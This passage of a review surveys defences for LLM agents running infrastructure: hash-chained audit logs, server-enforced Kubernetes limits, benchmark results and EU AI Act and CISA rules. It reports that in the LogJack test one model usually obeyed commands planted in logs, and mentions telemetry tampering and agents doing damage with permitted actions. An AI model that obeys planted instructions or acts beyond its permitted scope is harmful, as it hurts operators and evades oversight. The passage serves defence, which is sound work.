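Signing can also reveal deleted records if each record contains a hash, or short digital fingerprint, of the one before it. If someone removes a record from the middle, the hash in the next record no longer matches. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* recommends such chains but notes that an attacker could still flood the log or act through a channel that nobody records. The chain also fails if the log's operator can rewrite all of it, which is a problem when the customer doubts the operator.

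An agent needs a separate test to check whether a record is true, and the paper treats the problem as unsolved where no such test exists. An agent can check a claim that a disk is full by reading the disk, but it usually has no way to check a claim about why a stranger sent a request last week.

### Limits on what a system may do

Podala Narasimha (2026), in *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, argues that designers should assume an attacker already controls the agent and restrict what the agent can reach and change. The paper applies this to Kubernetes, software that runs applications across many machines. One rule forbids agents from deleting an application or reducing it to zero running copies. The server that carries out changes enforces this rule, so it still applies if an attacker steals the agent's credentials.

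The same rule would let an agent reduce a busy shop from 50 copies to one. Such rules block the harmful actions designers anticipated, but an agent with a false diagnosis can still do damage with permitted actions. Podala Narasimha therefore also recommends sending changes through a review process that records them and lets engineers reverse them.

Limits on actions help least when the harm comes from a system's conclusion, such as a summary that leaves out an attack. They are also hard to apply to fast systems such as automatic generation control in power grids, which acts too often for a person to approve each change. Blocking an action can also be unsafe. For example, a network that keeps its old routes can become congested.

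### Cleaner data, stronger models or narrower permissions

Researchers disagree about which defence deserves the most effort. The best evidence for focusing on cleaner data is that AIOpsShield and CrossCheck performed strongly in tests, but those results do not show that either would stop an attacker who had studied it.

The argument for stronger models is based on large differences between models in the same test. In LogJack, for example, one model usually followed the planted commands and another never did. In HunterAgent, the choice of model mattered less. Replacing GPT-4o with the open model Llama 3 70B lowered precision from 90.4 to 85.0 percent and recall from 81.5 to 72.0 percent. Removing the check against other records lowered precision far more. All the models in that comparison date from 2024, so newer ones might narrow the gap.

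Zhang and colleagues, in their paper on threat monitoring, argue that the main obstacle to using language models reliably is poor monitoring of the whole system, not a lack of capability in the models. They support this with a list of threats and ways to detect them, but they report no experiment. The threats include tampering with telemetry and manipulating user feedback, so the monitoring they recommend would also need protection from false data.

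Podala Narasimha gives a detailed design for narrower permissions but no measurements. The best evidence comes from NetInjectBench, where checking separate approval records stopped every unsafe change. That test used small, older models, but the result should depend little on the model because the check runs outside it.

Which defense should come first depends on what the system does. Permissions should come first for agents that change systems, because they can still block an action after the model has been fooled. Network controllers and power grids need better data, because their software already responds correctly to the data it receives. Stronger models matter most for security summaries, where the assistant has to read the attacker's text and takes no action that anyone could block.

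### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act sets rules for the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity of high-risk AI systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, these systems must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, including those in their surroundings. Backup systems are one permitted way to achieve this.

Two of the Act's provisions apply more directly to manipulated data. Developers of systems that keep learning after release must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. Where appropriate, developers must also guard against data poisoning, which here means manipulation of the training data, and against inputs designed to make a model err.

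Deliberately false votes on a chatbot's answers would fit the definition of data poisoning. A planted log entry usually would not, because the agent reads it without being trained on it, but it could count as an input designed to cause a mistake. The cybersecurity rules concern attacks by "unauthorised third parties", so they do not clearly cover a supplier that withholds records from its customers.

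Many of the systems in these cases would probably not count as high-risk. That category covers certain regulated products and a list of sensitive uses, such as safety components in the electricity supply. An agent that repairs an online shop would normally fall outside it.

In July 2026, the European Union postponed these rules. Article 15 now applies from 2 December 2027 to systems on the list of sensitive uses, and from 2 August 2028 to those in regulated products. Systems already in use by then are generally exempt unless their design later changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Under the same law, software used only for purposes such as efficiency or performance is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health or safety.

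### What CISA and its partners recommend

CISA published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* on 3 December 2025 with eight partners from the United States and six other countries. The document gives advice and is not legally binding. Operational technology means the computers that control physical equipment, such as pumps, turbines and traffic signals.

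CISA and its partners write that LLMs "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings. They advise operators to limit how far AI can control equipment without a person involved, and to log each AI system's inputs and outputs. They also prefer designs that send data out of the plant, so that the AI system has no permanent connection into the plant.

Several recommendations address false conclusions directly. Staff should learn to check an AI system's output against other evidence, such as a separate temperature sensor, a voltage reading or their own senses. Operators should also compare the expected number of false alarms with how often real faults occur.

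CISA and its partners also want every AI system to have a fallback to conventional automation or manual control. This protects a plant when the AI system fails but may not help when the readings are false, because the conventional controller could receive the same readings. A fallback against an attack like Stuxnet needs its own sensors, connected by a route that the attacker does not control.
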